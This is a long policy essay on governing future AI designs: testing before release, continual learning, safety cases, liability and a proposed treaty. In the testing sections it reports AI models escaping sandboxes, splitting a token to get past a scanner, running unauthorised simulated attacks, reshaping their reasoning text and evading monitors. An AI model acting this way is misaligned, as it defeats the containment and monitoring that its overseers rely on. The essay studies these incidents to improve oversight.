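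Developers could also have to show how quickly they can stop an agent. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training got around restrictions meant to keep it offline and contacted a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring software alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for roughly another two and a half hours. A required stopping time would apply equally well to an agent that had never learned language.

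After the Hugging Face break-in, METR proposed that companies systematically log cases where agents clearly violate their developers' or users' intentions, and investigate the motives behind the most serious ones. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of such incidents across the major AI companies. Motives will be harder to establish for an agent that doesn't reason in words, though rerunning the task with a different reward would help.

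A regulator could require the developer of a brain-like system to submit its reward code before training at scale, with an argument for why those rewards would lead the system to care about people. Independent experts would then look for ways the system could earn the reward by hurting someone. Byrnes has publicly asked Silver and Sutton for much the same thing. If he is right that nobody has such a reward yet, no developer could pass this test today, and the regulator would have to choose between forbidding powerful brain-like systems and allowing them only under strict containment.

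## Would testing before release still give warning?

Reward code can look sensible and still produce a dangerous agent, so someone has to test the trained agent. For language models, most of that testing happens shortly before release.

### The usual sequence

After a company finishes training a model, testers try to find out whether that fixed version can do something dangerous, such as help design a biological weapon or break into a well-defended network. They give it tools, set it long tasks and reword their instructions many times, because a model that can do a task may still fail if it isn't asked in the right way. If the results cross a threshold the company set in advance, the company adds safeguards and tests those too. Then it releases the model.

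METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes this pattern in leading companies' policies, which also set conditions for halting development if safeguards fall short. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds for dangerous abilities. OpenAI won't deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

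Testing before release gives warning only if three conditions hold. The model's abilities must stay roughly the same after testing. Testers must be able to draw those abilities out, which they mostly do with written prompts. And the greatest danger must come after release, since a test at the end of development can't prevent harm that happened earlier.

### Abilities that grow after the test

A model can become more capable after its developer has tested it, even if its weights never change. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and GovAI, call such improvements non-model gains in *Position* and describe several kinds.

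Inference gain comes from using extra compute at inference, which let a small model with 4 billion weights perform about as well as OpenAI's larger o3-mini. Systems gain comes from the software around a model. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which gives a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown security flaw. Asset gain comes from things the developer doesn't have, such as a government's classified data on pathogens. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved a model as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute would have.

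These gains cost little compared with pretraining, and anyone can copy a published method for organising a model's work. A developer can therefore test honestly and still underestimate what its customers will achieve. Goemans and colleagues suggest that testers estimate what a user with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, rather than look for the model's absolute limit. They still want testing before release, but want governments to rely on it less. Their examples are better evidence that gains can come from outside the model than that those gains are large overall, since a small model that matches a bigger one on a few benchmarks may be much worse at other work. They accept that better measurements are needed.

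Continual learning would make the problem much worse. If researchers overcome catastrophic forgetting, a system could fail a test today and master the task next week. Goemans and colleagues warn that it could also lose its safety training by accident, or that a malicious user could teach it bad habits. Byrnes adds that a brain-like system's most important ability would be working out things it doesn't yet know, so testing only its current knowledge would reveal little about what it could later do.

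A rule requiring new tests after release would have to specify what triggers them, because a requirement to "test regularly" would be easy to satisfy and nearly useless. The amount of new experience is a better trigger than calendar time, since a system might spend a month idle or learn from 10,000 copies at once. Any sudden improvement at ordinary work should also trigger a test. Where customers' copies learn separately, the rule would also have to specify which ones to test, with a copy in a virology laboratory, for example, coming before one in a warehouse.

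Testers would need to measure what the system can learn as well as what it knows. They could give an isolated copy some textbooks and a week to study, then test it. They would delete the copy afterwards, because it may have learned the dangerous material they were testing for. The testing rule should also specify in advance what happens after a bad result, such as pausing all learning or restoring earlier weights.

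The time between tests depends on how close the system is to the danger line. Let L be the score that counts as dangerous, s the latest score, g the fastest weekly improvement so far and r the number of weeks it takes to run a test and act on it. The longest safe gap is then

(L − s) / g − r

Suppose the danger line is 50, the system scores 20, its fastest improvement so far was 5 points a week, and testing and reacting take two weeks. At that rate the system would reach the line in six weeks, so the next test must start within four. Once the system scores 40, there is no time to wait between tests, and the developer has to stop the learning while it runs the next one. This calculation assumes that the system won't improve faster than it has before. If it began gaining 15 points a week after scoring 20, it would cross the line in two weeks, well before the next test.

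An RL-centred agent whose weights stay fixed after release would be easier to manage, because its developer would mainly need to retest it when its tools or stored memory changed.

### Testing an agent that can't read the question

An agent without language can't answer a written question, so testers have to put it in an environment and watch what it does. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, is a useful example of such a test. Each task is a small game on a grid of coloured cells, with no instructions. The player has to act to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people who were also new to the game. If people finish a level in 40 actions and an agent finishes it in 200, the agent is a fifth as efficient.

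Today's language models also take the test. In OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize says the model beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96 per cent of levels. But the games don't require language, so an agent like AlphaZero could play them. Because the score counts actions, it measures how quickly an agent learns something new, which is what testers most need to know about a system that keeps learning.

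ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure danger. Its games contain no people to deceive and nothing valuable to break, so a high score is weak evidence of whether an agent could run a fraud or make a pathogen, and no evidence of whether it would. The games are also far shorter than a months-long project. A low score can mislead too. An agent that learned through a robot's cameras and joints might do badly on coloured grids because they look unfamiliar, but still be very capable in a factory.

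A test for dangerous behaviour has to give the model an opportunity to behave dangerously, at least in simulation. The UK's AI Security Institute did this in simulations that began with a permitted cybersecurity task and tested for unauthorised attacks. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, Astra completed an unauthorised attack through the software supply chain in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs, Astra invented identities and tried to slip malicious code into open-source projects. All the tools were simulated, so no real system was at risk.

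Testers could build a similar environment for an agent without language. However, the attacks became much rarer when the institute told Astra that anything not listed was off limits. An agent without language couldn't understand that instruction, so its developer would have to build the limit into its training or its surroundings.

Testers could estimate the worst that an agent without language could do by rewarding an isolated copy for performing the dangerous task. OpenAI used a related method before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, fine-tuning them for harmful uses to estimate the worst case. This would be harder with an RL-centred agent, because the agent would need a realistic simulator and perhaps months of practice. The test would also produce an agent trained to do the dangerous task, so testers would have to guard it closely and delete it afterwards.

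### When there is no reasoning to read

A model with bad intentions can still score well, so testers of language models also read its chain of thought, the text it writes while working on a problem. This text can show that a model plans to cheat or is failing a test on purpose. Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on the Hugging Face investigation, said the work would have been much harder without these transcripts, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026).

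This source of warning is already weakening in hybrid models. When OpenAI launched Astra in September 2026, it reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Monitorability is how reliably someone can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

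OpenAI ran more than 13,000 tasks to test whether a model could alter its reasoning text on request. Financial Express reports that, on reasoning of around 1,000 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. A model that can control this text could use it to mislead whoever reads it. Astra also sometimes wrote less when testers told it they were monitoring its reasoning. In some successful simulated attacks, it used its tools without writing any reasoning.

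However, OpenAI says the finding comes largely from tests in which researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, and that it found no sign of the model hiding messages inside innocent-looking text. Astra also produced about half as many serious warnings as its predecessor in a simulation of 54,000 coding tasks. But this good behaviour is harder to trust if Astra's reasoning is less visible. OpenAI later added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

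In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading monitors in some tests and more often showed signs of detecting that it was being tested. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects that reading a model's reasoning will soon lose most of its value, though he accepts that monitors that see both reasoning and actions can still catch some kinds of sabotage.

An RL-centred agent might never reason in words, leaving testers no written reasoning to read. A brain-like system might talk, but its speech could be a poor guide to its plans, as people's speech sometimes is. Testers could instead monitor the network's internal activity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that OpenAI runs on its models' internal activity at every token. In principle, such classifiers could work on a network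 that never produces words. But a classifier needs labelled examples of suspicious activity, and in a language model the written reasoning helps engineers label them. In a wordless agent, engineers could label only the misbehaviour they had already seen in its actions.

OpenAI's later proposals for industry rules rely even more on language. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants companies to prove they have adequate safeguards before their models pass set levels of ability. At the first level, the focus would be monitorability. OpenAI would measure ability partly by perplexity, or how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard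 to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. It would also not be a relevant measure for an agent that never learned to predict text.

### Danger before release

Even with hybrid models, some of the danger now comes before release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an unreleased model that could work alone for very long periods, which the company gave to some of its staff. They asked it to improve a method for training a small language model and to post the results only on Slack. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the sealed software environment meant to contain it, then got out and posted the results publicly on GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked it from using a password-like token, so it split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when needed.

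OpenAI's existing tests had caught none of this behaviour. The company suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that follows an entire task. This approach works well for small mistakes but would be a terrible way to discover that a system can make a pandemic virus. Company rules also focus more on models already on sale. The process for assessing the most severe risks in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models it has released and only "in some cases" those it uses internally.

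Byrnes describes a more extreme case. He thinks it would take zero to 30 person-years of research to get from a brain-like system's first impressive results to superintelligence, and that this could take anywhere from no time to two years. At the fastest, a single training run would pass both points, perhaps within the same week. By contrast, AI 2027, a forecast based on language models, puts a similar gap at millions of person-years. Byrnes thinks the developers might still be exploring what the system can do when it becomes superintelligent, so they might never deploy it, even inside the company. A test scheduled for just before release would then never take place.

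Byrnes compares the system to AlphaZero. A system that starts from nothing has to reach human level by itself, and he expects whatever got it that far to keep working. Developers could then enlarge it, speed it up and make copies that share what they learn. He can't think of an obstacle that would delay superintelligence for years without also preventing the system from doing anything impressive.

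His interval is so short partly because he starts counting only when the new design first does something that language models can't. Years of visible progress could come before that point, but only specialists would be watching.

One reply is that early versions may learn badly, and people who watch a clumsy system pick up new skills week after week may take the danger seriously while it is still weak. This is plausible for a robot or an assistant that a company sells to the public, but less so for a program in a small laboratory, where the only people watching may badly want it to succeed.

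Another reply is that most technologies improve through many small steps. Byrnes considers a version he associates with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. In this version, developers could enlarge, speed up and copy systems before they reached human level, and would do so early to compensate for a mediocre algorithm, so the advantages would arrive gradually. Byrnes answers that progress would be gradual only if something held it back, and he can't see what would. But his failure to foresee an obstacle is weak evidence that there won't be one, because nobody has built this system and engineers often discover what is difficult about a machine only when they try to make it work.

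The AlphaZero comparison also partly supports the gradual view. AlphaZero improved very quickly, but gradually enough that its developers could measure its strength along the way. If a brain-like system grew up in two weeks instead of 20 years, as Byrnes expects, each day of training would correspond to nearly a year and a half of childhood, and each hour to about three weeks. Hourly automatic tests could follow that development quite closely, but they would help only if the developers had prepared them beforehand and were willing to stop the run.

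Evidence from systems well below human level could help decide between these views. If researchers built a program that learned as flexibly as a mouse, they could count the person-years needed to build one that learned as flexibly as a monkey. Byrnes's forecast would look much more likely if a few people managed it in months, mainly by making the program larger, while the gradual view would look much more likely if it took hundreds of person-years and dozens of separate fixes. Researchers could also remove their improvements one at a time to see whether one idea or many accounted for the progress. Astera's plan to publish its work would make this evidence easier to get. The evidence might still come too late, since a mouse-level program would impress few people and perhaps nobody would count the person-years.

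### Moving the checks into training

If danger can arise during training, developers must check for it then too. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before a developer continues any frontier RL run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case requires the developer to argue that the system is safe, whereas evaluators testing a system before release look for signs of danger. Engineers in other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, but OpenAI admits that it can't yet make the argument as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power.

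The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes what the documents would cover. Developers would clean up training tasks that reward cheating, and they would attack their own sandboxes with partly trained models to find gaps. They would store records of the agent's actions where nobody could alter them, and a live monitor would pause the run if something went wrong. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers would review each case and any of them could veto the run. By November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases, and that a model needed a safety review to move from research to internal use and then to release.

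The proposal suits an RL-centred company in one way, because nearly all of the company's training is reinforcement learning. Sandboxes, secure records and automatic pauses also work without language. But OpenAI also thinks developers should train frontier models without live internet access, which would rule out much of the real-world experience that Silver and Sutton want. And the September guidelines cover only RL training, not what happens once people start to use the model. A brain-like system that never stops learning would still be training while people used it, so the developer would have to keep renewing the safety case for as long as the system ran.

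The main weakness is that the company is judging itself. A manager with a veto has a career to protect and probably owns shares in the company. Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access to its unreleased models and records, could be more independent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company in September 2026 to accepting them, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. These evaluators could notice a change in the reward function months before the model was finished. The Hugging Face investigation suggests that outsiders can add to a company's own analysis, since METR's account of the agents' motives differed from OpenAI's first one. But embedded evaluators depend on the company for access, and seeing a problem doesn't give them the power to stop a training run.

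Governments could give evaluators the power to block a release, though OpenAI has not asked for this. Its federal blueprint of June 2026 would require government evaluation of the most capable models, but the evaluators could only recommend safeguards, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. The company's September appeal to Congress also asked for independent assessments of only "the most advanced" systems, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*.

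### The laboratory with ten chips

Probably none of these checks would cover a small laboratory working on a brain-like design. It has made no pledge to admit evaluators, European law mostly exempts its research until it puts a system on the market, and its program wouldn't count as one of the most capable until its abilities suddenly jumped. Evaluators also couldn't visit every group. If 10,000 groups could train such a system, placing two evaluators in each would take 20,000 people, and very few people understand both AI safety and the relevant neuroscience.

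Cost is a smaller obstacle to monitoring than it seems. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computation it monitors, so monitoring all of a $13,000 training run would add about $2,600. Staff are the expensive part, because OpenAI expects its teams to pause a suspicious run if they can't rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes, so someone has to be available day and night. A laboratory with five researchers could instead let the software stop the run automatically and accept some false alarms.

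METR has also written a template for developers not yet at the frontier, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, which starts with cheap preliminary tests. A small laboratory could adapt it into a safety case of a few pages, describing how it has isolated its chips, how often it saves and tests the system, and what result would make it stop. It is hard to get researchers to write one when they think they are working on a toy. A funder or university could require one whenever a new method needs far less data than usual, because that result would come before the system did anything impressive.

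## Which measures hold up whichever design arrives?

A condition on a research grant can apply even to a laboratory with ten chips, because it depends on who funds the work, not how the AI learns. Other measures that don't name a design impose duties on a company, or impose them once a harm has occurred or a system has shown a particular capability. These measures cover more designs than a compute threshold does, but most are still hard to apply to a small group that works in private.

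### Rules for companies

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating large AI developers instead of particular models. Their sample wording would cover developers that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development last year or plan to this year. They leave open what duties these developers would have, which could range from disclosing safety tests to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face.

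Under a law that regulates AI companies rather than individual models, officials wouldn't have to decide what counts as training compute, or when a system that keeps learning becomes a new model. The law could require a company to report regularly on any major new abilities it had found in its systems, released or not. It could also cover how the company guards a secret algorithm, which rules about models leave out.

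A spending test suits neolabs better than California's revenue test, since a company with no sales still spends money. But a threshold of $1 billion a year is too high to cover most of them. Ineffable would reach it only by spending nearly all its funding in one year, and Astera has pledged only about a tenth of the threshold per year. A $50 million threshold would probably cover both. It would still miss a team of ten researchers who cost $300,000 each and train a brain-like system for $13,000, because they would spend only about $3 million. A threshold low enough to cover that team would also cover many ordinary start-ups.

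Another gap in the sample wording is that it covers training on "extensive, diverse datasets", so the developer of an RL-centred agent could argue, as in California, that the agent's experience is not a data set. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer the wording only as an illustration, and legislators could close this gap by referring to the range of abilities a developer is trying to create.

Companies might also try to split their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related firms as one, and that so few companies are at the frontier that the splitting would be obvious. They are more concerned that dangerous abilities will spread to developers well behind the frontier, and admit they have no very good answer to that. Strict rules on who may use or possess powerful models might then be necessary, but they would threaten personal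 liberty and might not work without close international cooperation.

### Liability, incidents and insiders

Liability makes people pay for harm they carelessly cause. In the United States, developers already have a general duty to take reasonable care, and a court can apply it to any design. *Liability for Misuse of Models* describes Dean Ball's more elaborate scheme, in which the government would license private organisations to set safety standards. Companies that met the standards would get some protection from lawsuits over what their customers did. The Dispatch points out that companies will join only if they fear being sued.

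Liability may do little to deter a small laboratory. Suppose it has $5 million in assets and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 million a year, but the laboratory can't lose more than it owns, so it expects to pay only $5,000. Compulsory insurance would correct this, because an insurer would charge at least $1 million a year and would probably inspect the laboratory first. But no one could enforce the requirement without knowing that the laboratory existed. Continual learning also makes liability harder to assign, since a developer could blame a customer for teaching the system to behave badly.

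Incident reporting lets officials learn from small failures before a large one happens. The American state laws now require reports only from frontier developers. A law that worked for any design would define an incident by what happened, such as a system escaping its sandbox or entering someone else's computer without permission. The Hugging Face break-in would meet that definition even if the agents had not been language models. But reporting gives no warning if a system goes from harmless to dangerous without any small failures in between.

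For a brain-like design, the most important event to report may be a discovery. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, include a secure channel for such reports in the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A researcher who accidentally found a much cheaper way to train general AI could report it there without publishing it.

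The draft by Scher and colleagues also protects whistleblowers, including contractors, suppliers and relatives who help. It would cancel any confidentiality agreement that prevented a report, and offer asylum to people in danger. Their definition of AI, adapted from a US Senate bill on whistleblowers, includes systems that "learn from experience", so it would cover all three designs, although they concede that it may be too broad.

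The chance that someone speaks up depends on how many people know. If each person has an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting a danger, the probability of at least one report is over 99 per cent in a group of 100 (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰), but only about 40 per cent in a group of ten. It is probably lower still for ten friends with the same outlook, and if they think they are working on a toy system, they will see no danger to report.

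### Rules based on ability

Governments could also impose duties when a system shows a dangerous ability, however its developer built it. The European Commission's power to designate a model partly works this way. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that such a trigger would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities. They also think there is too little agreement about which abilities are dangerous and how to measure them. Requiring all developers who spend above a modest level to run the same tests would remove the advantage of not looking. It wouldn't help with a small group that spends less, or with a system that learns a dangerous ability after the tests.

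Watson's *Beyond Compute* proposes combining many measurements in one index. Assessors would score a system from 0 to 10 on each of 13 factors, multiply each score by a weight and add up the results. Training compute has a weight of only 7 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for algorithmic efficiency and 11 per cent each for autonomy and emergent capabilities (abilities that nobody programmed or expected).

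A system that needed little computing power could still get a high total. Even if a brain-like system scored zero for training compute, size, data, compute during use and distributed training, it would lose only a third of the available points.

Adding the scores can also hide an extreme result. A system that scored 10 for emergent capabilities and autonomy but zero for everything else would total 2.2 out of 10. A system that scored 4 on every factor would total 4, so officials working down the list would inspect it first. Watson could fix this by making any single very high score a reason for review. The weights also need more justification, and it is unclear whether a well-aligned system should score high or low on the factor called value alignment. The index would be most useful for comparing systems that officials already know about, because nobody can score a system for deceptiveness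 without studying it closely.

### Funders and wider defences

A funder could require grant recipients to write a short safety plan, promise to report surprising results, and decide in advance what not to publish. Biologists accepted similar limits after a 1975 conference at Asilomar, when they followed voluntary guidelines on combining DNA from different organisms that ruled out some especially dangerous experiments. Funding conditions don't restrict people who pay for their own research, and Astera's donor would have to impose them on himself.

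Stronger defences don't require anyone to find the developer. Companies that make DNA can screen orders, utilities can fix vulnerable software, and hospitals can prepare for new diseases. Ball and Ramakrishnan think massive spending on such defences would be justified if dangerous abilities spread widely, and they expect the best AI models to help.

Scher and colleagues doubt that this would be enough. Some attacks, possibly including biological ones, may cost far less than the defences against them. Even where defenders eventually have the advantage, attackers may get the new technology first. These are good reasons not to rely on defences alone, but a defence that stops most attackers is still worth having. Byrnes expects defences to fail against superintelligence because it would find opportunities nobody had thought to close off.

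The table gives a rough judgement of how well each measure would work for each design. The last column assumes that a small group can afford to train a brain-like system.

| Measure | Who could enforce it | Hybrid | RL-centred | Cheap brain-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company rules | National regulators | Good | Good, with better wording | Poor |
| Liability | Courts and insurers | Fair | Fair | Poor |
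| Incident reporting | A safety agency | Good | Good | Fair, if it includes discoveries |
| Whistleblower protection | Courts and labour regulators | Good | Good | Poor |
| Ability-based duties | Regulators with technical staff | Fair | Fair | Poor |
| Weighted index | Regulators with technical staff | Fair | Fair | Fair, once officials know of the system |
| Funding conditions | Funders and universities | Poor | Poor | Fair |
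| Stronger defences | Health agencies, utilities, software companies | Fair | Fair | Fair, until superintelligence |

Funding conditions are the only measure that works better for the brain-like design than for the others, because large companies don't need grants. They are also cheap, so they are a sensible addition to company rules.

### Restricting the research

If a small group could train a dangerous system once it knew how, governments might try to stop anyone from finding out how. The MIRI treaty would do this, and Scher and colleagues wrote it as an agreement between the United States and China that other countries would later join. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says the treaty aims to prevent superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which could take decades.

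The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval from American and Chinese inspectors for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The ban would stop companies from training new leading models, since even DeepSeek's R1 used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using existing models. The treaty's definition of training includes reinforcement learning and self-play, so it would also cover RL-centred designs.

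Byrnes guesses that training a brain-like system would take 2 × 10²² FLOP, which is above the level at which the treaty requires approval. But the treaty requires monitoring only for clusters with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. At 40 per cent of their full speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴ FLOP, which is impractical, but only 36 days to reach 2 × 10²². A small laboratory could therefore train Byrnes's system illegally on unmonitored chips.

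Scher and colleagues know that limits on computing power would weaken over time. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, a result that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need only 2 × 10²² in about three and a half years. A new design could reduce it much faster. They would therefore also restrict research on:

- training methods that would make general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
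- ways to train AI outside monitored data centres
- better AI chips and ways of making them.

Under the treaty, an international technical body would sort this research into work that governments must monitor and work they must ban. Nobody could fund, teach, supervise or publish banned work. Medical diagnosis, drug discovery and robots for specific jobs would remain legal. The accompanying notes list brain-inspired AI as a field that the treaty could restrict if the field seemed likely to lead to superintelligence.

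To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics and keep track of their jobs. They would also place auditors in high-risk organisations and use their intelligence services. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential, but they admit that work on alternative designs might involve only a few people with ordinary hardware. A country would have to accept at most 20 short-notice inspections a year, so if it had 1,000 groups capable of this work, inspecting each one once would take 50 years.

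The restrictions would therefore be easiest to enforce against the large companies, which governments can already find. The restrictions might still slow work on a brain-like design, because most researchers obey the law and want to publish and get paid. An illegal project would have trouble hiring people or asking other experts for help.

A broad ban could do serious harm to science. A neuroscientist who studies the cortex to treat epilepsy might discover something about how it learns, and couldn't know in advance whether the result would be legal to publish. Some researchers would avoid the subject. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), Scher acknowledges that it is hard to distinguish harmless AI work from dangerous work. A narrow ban would restrict less science but would be easier to evade.

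Civil liberties would suffer too, because officials would question people about their ideas and follow their careers, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. The United States has treated some nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, but its courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

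Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse these powers, but they argue that the alternative is worse because a private company might build superintelligence and leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. They would limit abuse by giving officials narrow powers, requiring openness and making several countries share control. Their argument is persuasive if superintelligence is close and the treaty would prevent it, but much weaker if a brain-like design is 25 years away or a secret project could build one anyway. People would then lose some freedom for decades and might gain little safety.

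### Whom do campaigns against language models help?

Byrnes worries that public campaigns to slow AI focus too much on language models. Researchers who want to replace these models can say they dislike them too and present their own work as safer, as many sincerely do.

A long-time volunteer for PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, replied to Byrnes's essay that the group objects to increasing AI's capabilities, whatever the design. This is a fair account of what PauseAI wants, but Byrnes also worries about what its campaigns will achieve. Tan, a critic of the group, thinks it assumes that governments can stop more advanced AI by stopping big laboratories from training bigger models. If a campaign stopped only that training, researchers with a cheaper method could carry on.

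A limit that applied only to language models might make it easier for developers of other designs to get money and staff. François Chollet, who created the ARC series of AI tests, has argued that excitement about language models set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years because it drew attention away from other ideas. If he is right, such a limit would return some attention to those ideas. Watson similarly argues that narrow limits on computing power could push developers towards methods that are harder to govern.

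On the other hand, people who have learned to worry about language models may be more willing to support rules for whatever comes next. Campaigners could keep that support and answer Byrnes by opposing, for example, any system that learns most jobs as quickly as a human, unless its developer can show that it is safe. Someone developing a brain-like system could happily sign a petition against giant chatbots, but could not honestly sign one with this broader demand.

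### Choosing without knowing the design

Governments have to choose policies before they know which design will succeed. One way to compare the options is by their regret, which is the best result available in a given scenario minus the result of the chosen policy. A policy has zero regret if no other option would have done better.

The example below compares three policies, using invented numbers to illustrate the method. The language-model-specific policy relies on compute thresholds, refusal tests and checks before release. The design-neutral policy relies on company rules, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The mixed policy includes all of these measures. Each result is a score out of 100 for harm prevented, after subtracting the policy's costs, with the regret in brackets.

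| Policy | Hybrid arrives | RL-centred arrives | Brain-like arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model-specific | 90 (0) | 40 (25) | 10 (30) |
| Design-neutral | 60 (30) | 65 (0) | 40 (0) |
| Mixed | 82 (8) | 57 (8) | 32 (8) |

The mixed policy scores 8 points below the better of the other two in each scenario, because running both sets of rules takes extra inspectors, paperwork and official attention. Its regret is therefore 8 whichever design arrives.

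A policy's expected regret is the sum of its regret in each scenario multiplied by that scenario's probability. If a hybrid has an 80 per cent chance and the other two designs have 10 per cent each, the expected regret of the language-model-specific policy is 0.8 × 0 + 0.1 × 25 + 0.1 × 30, or 5.5.

| Chance of hybrid, RL-centred, brain-like | Language-model-specific | Design-neutral | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
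| 80%, 10%, 10% | 5.5 | 24 | 8 |
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 13.75 | 15 | 8 |
| 20%, 40%, 40% | 22 | 6 | 8 |

Each policy has the lowest expected regret in one row. A government that is fairly sure hybrids will stay ahead should keep rules made for language models, and one that expects them to fall behind should choose neutral rules. The mixed policy is best for a government whose expectations lie between those two. A government that can't estimate the chances could also choose the mixed policy, because it has the smallest worst-case regret, at 8 compared with 30 for each of the others.

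The points lost by hedging matter as much as the probabilities. The mixed policy is best in the middle row if hedging loses fewer than 13.75 points, and in the top row if it loses fewer than 5.5. The parts of a hedge that lose the fewest points, such as whistleblower protection that applies to every design, are therefore worth having even if a government thinks hybrids will very probably win.

Regret depends on how much the choice of policy can change the outcome, not on how bad the scenario is. Suppose neutral rules hardly help with a brain-like design and score 12 there instead of 40. The language-model-specific policy's regret in that scenario then falls from 30 to 2, and its expected regret in the middle row falls to 6.75, so it beats the mixed policy. If Byrnes is right that governments can do very little about brain-like AI, that scenario should therefore have little influence on the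 choice between these three policies. The scenario would be a much better reason to fund research into measures that might work, such as built-in rewards that make a system care about people.

The 30 points for the regret of not having neutral rules could also be far too low, if those rules would prevent even a small share of the harm from a disaster that killed billions of people. The mixed policy would then be worthwhile even if the chance of a brain-like design was small. Much of the disagreement about hedging is about how high to set the regret score, and nobody has good evidence for it.

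### Keeping specific rules and planning to change them

The case for concentrating on existing systems is strong. Hybrid models broke into real companies in 2026, while no brain-like AGI has harmed anyone. The rules for hybrids are also unfinished. According to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the American advocacy group ARI, no law or current proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. Few officials understand AI well, and working on imaginary designs leaves them less time for real ones.

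Rules for unknown designs may also be so broad that nobody can tell what they require. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a Texas bill, considered in early 2025, that would have made businesses write risk plans for AI systems that affect people's access to jobs or services. They think a business might have needed a plan just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. That bill regulated uses of AI, but a law covering every program that learns from experience could be unclear in the same way.

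The best reply is to keep the specific rules and agree in advance on what evidence would justify changing them. Companies would know which rules currently applied, and officials wouldn't have to restart the argument when a new design appeared.

| Evidence | Agreed change |
|---|---|
| An agent trained without human text does paid work in several unrelated fields | Count recorded experience as a data set and simulation as training compute |
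| Two independent teams match a leading model with a hundredth of its training compute | Lower the compute threshold for that method |
| A system on sale gains a dangerous ability it lacked when last tested | Require new tests after a set amount of experience |
| A program learns many unrelated skills from as little data as an animal needs | Start funding conditions and confidential reporting for similar research |

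Each trigger needs someone to decide whether the evidence meets it, a deadline for deciding, and a rule for what happens if nobody acts. California's yearly review of its definitions has a deadline, but the legislature can ignore the advice. The MIRI treaty would go further by letting the head of its technical body change a threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council approved it. A national law could copy this, so that officials could act quickly but couldn't keep an emergency rule in force on their own authority.

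Someone also has to notice the evidence. Watson recommends tracking milestones across different kinds of AI and holding foresight exercises twice a year, which would fit well with Caputo's idea of following technical approaches instead of individual companies. Developers might hide a result to avoid new duties, so the triggers would work better with whistleblower protection.

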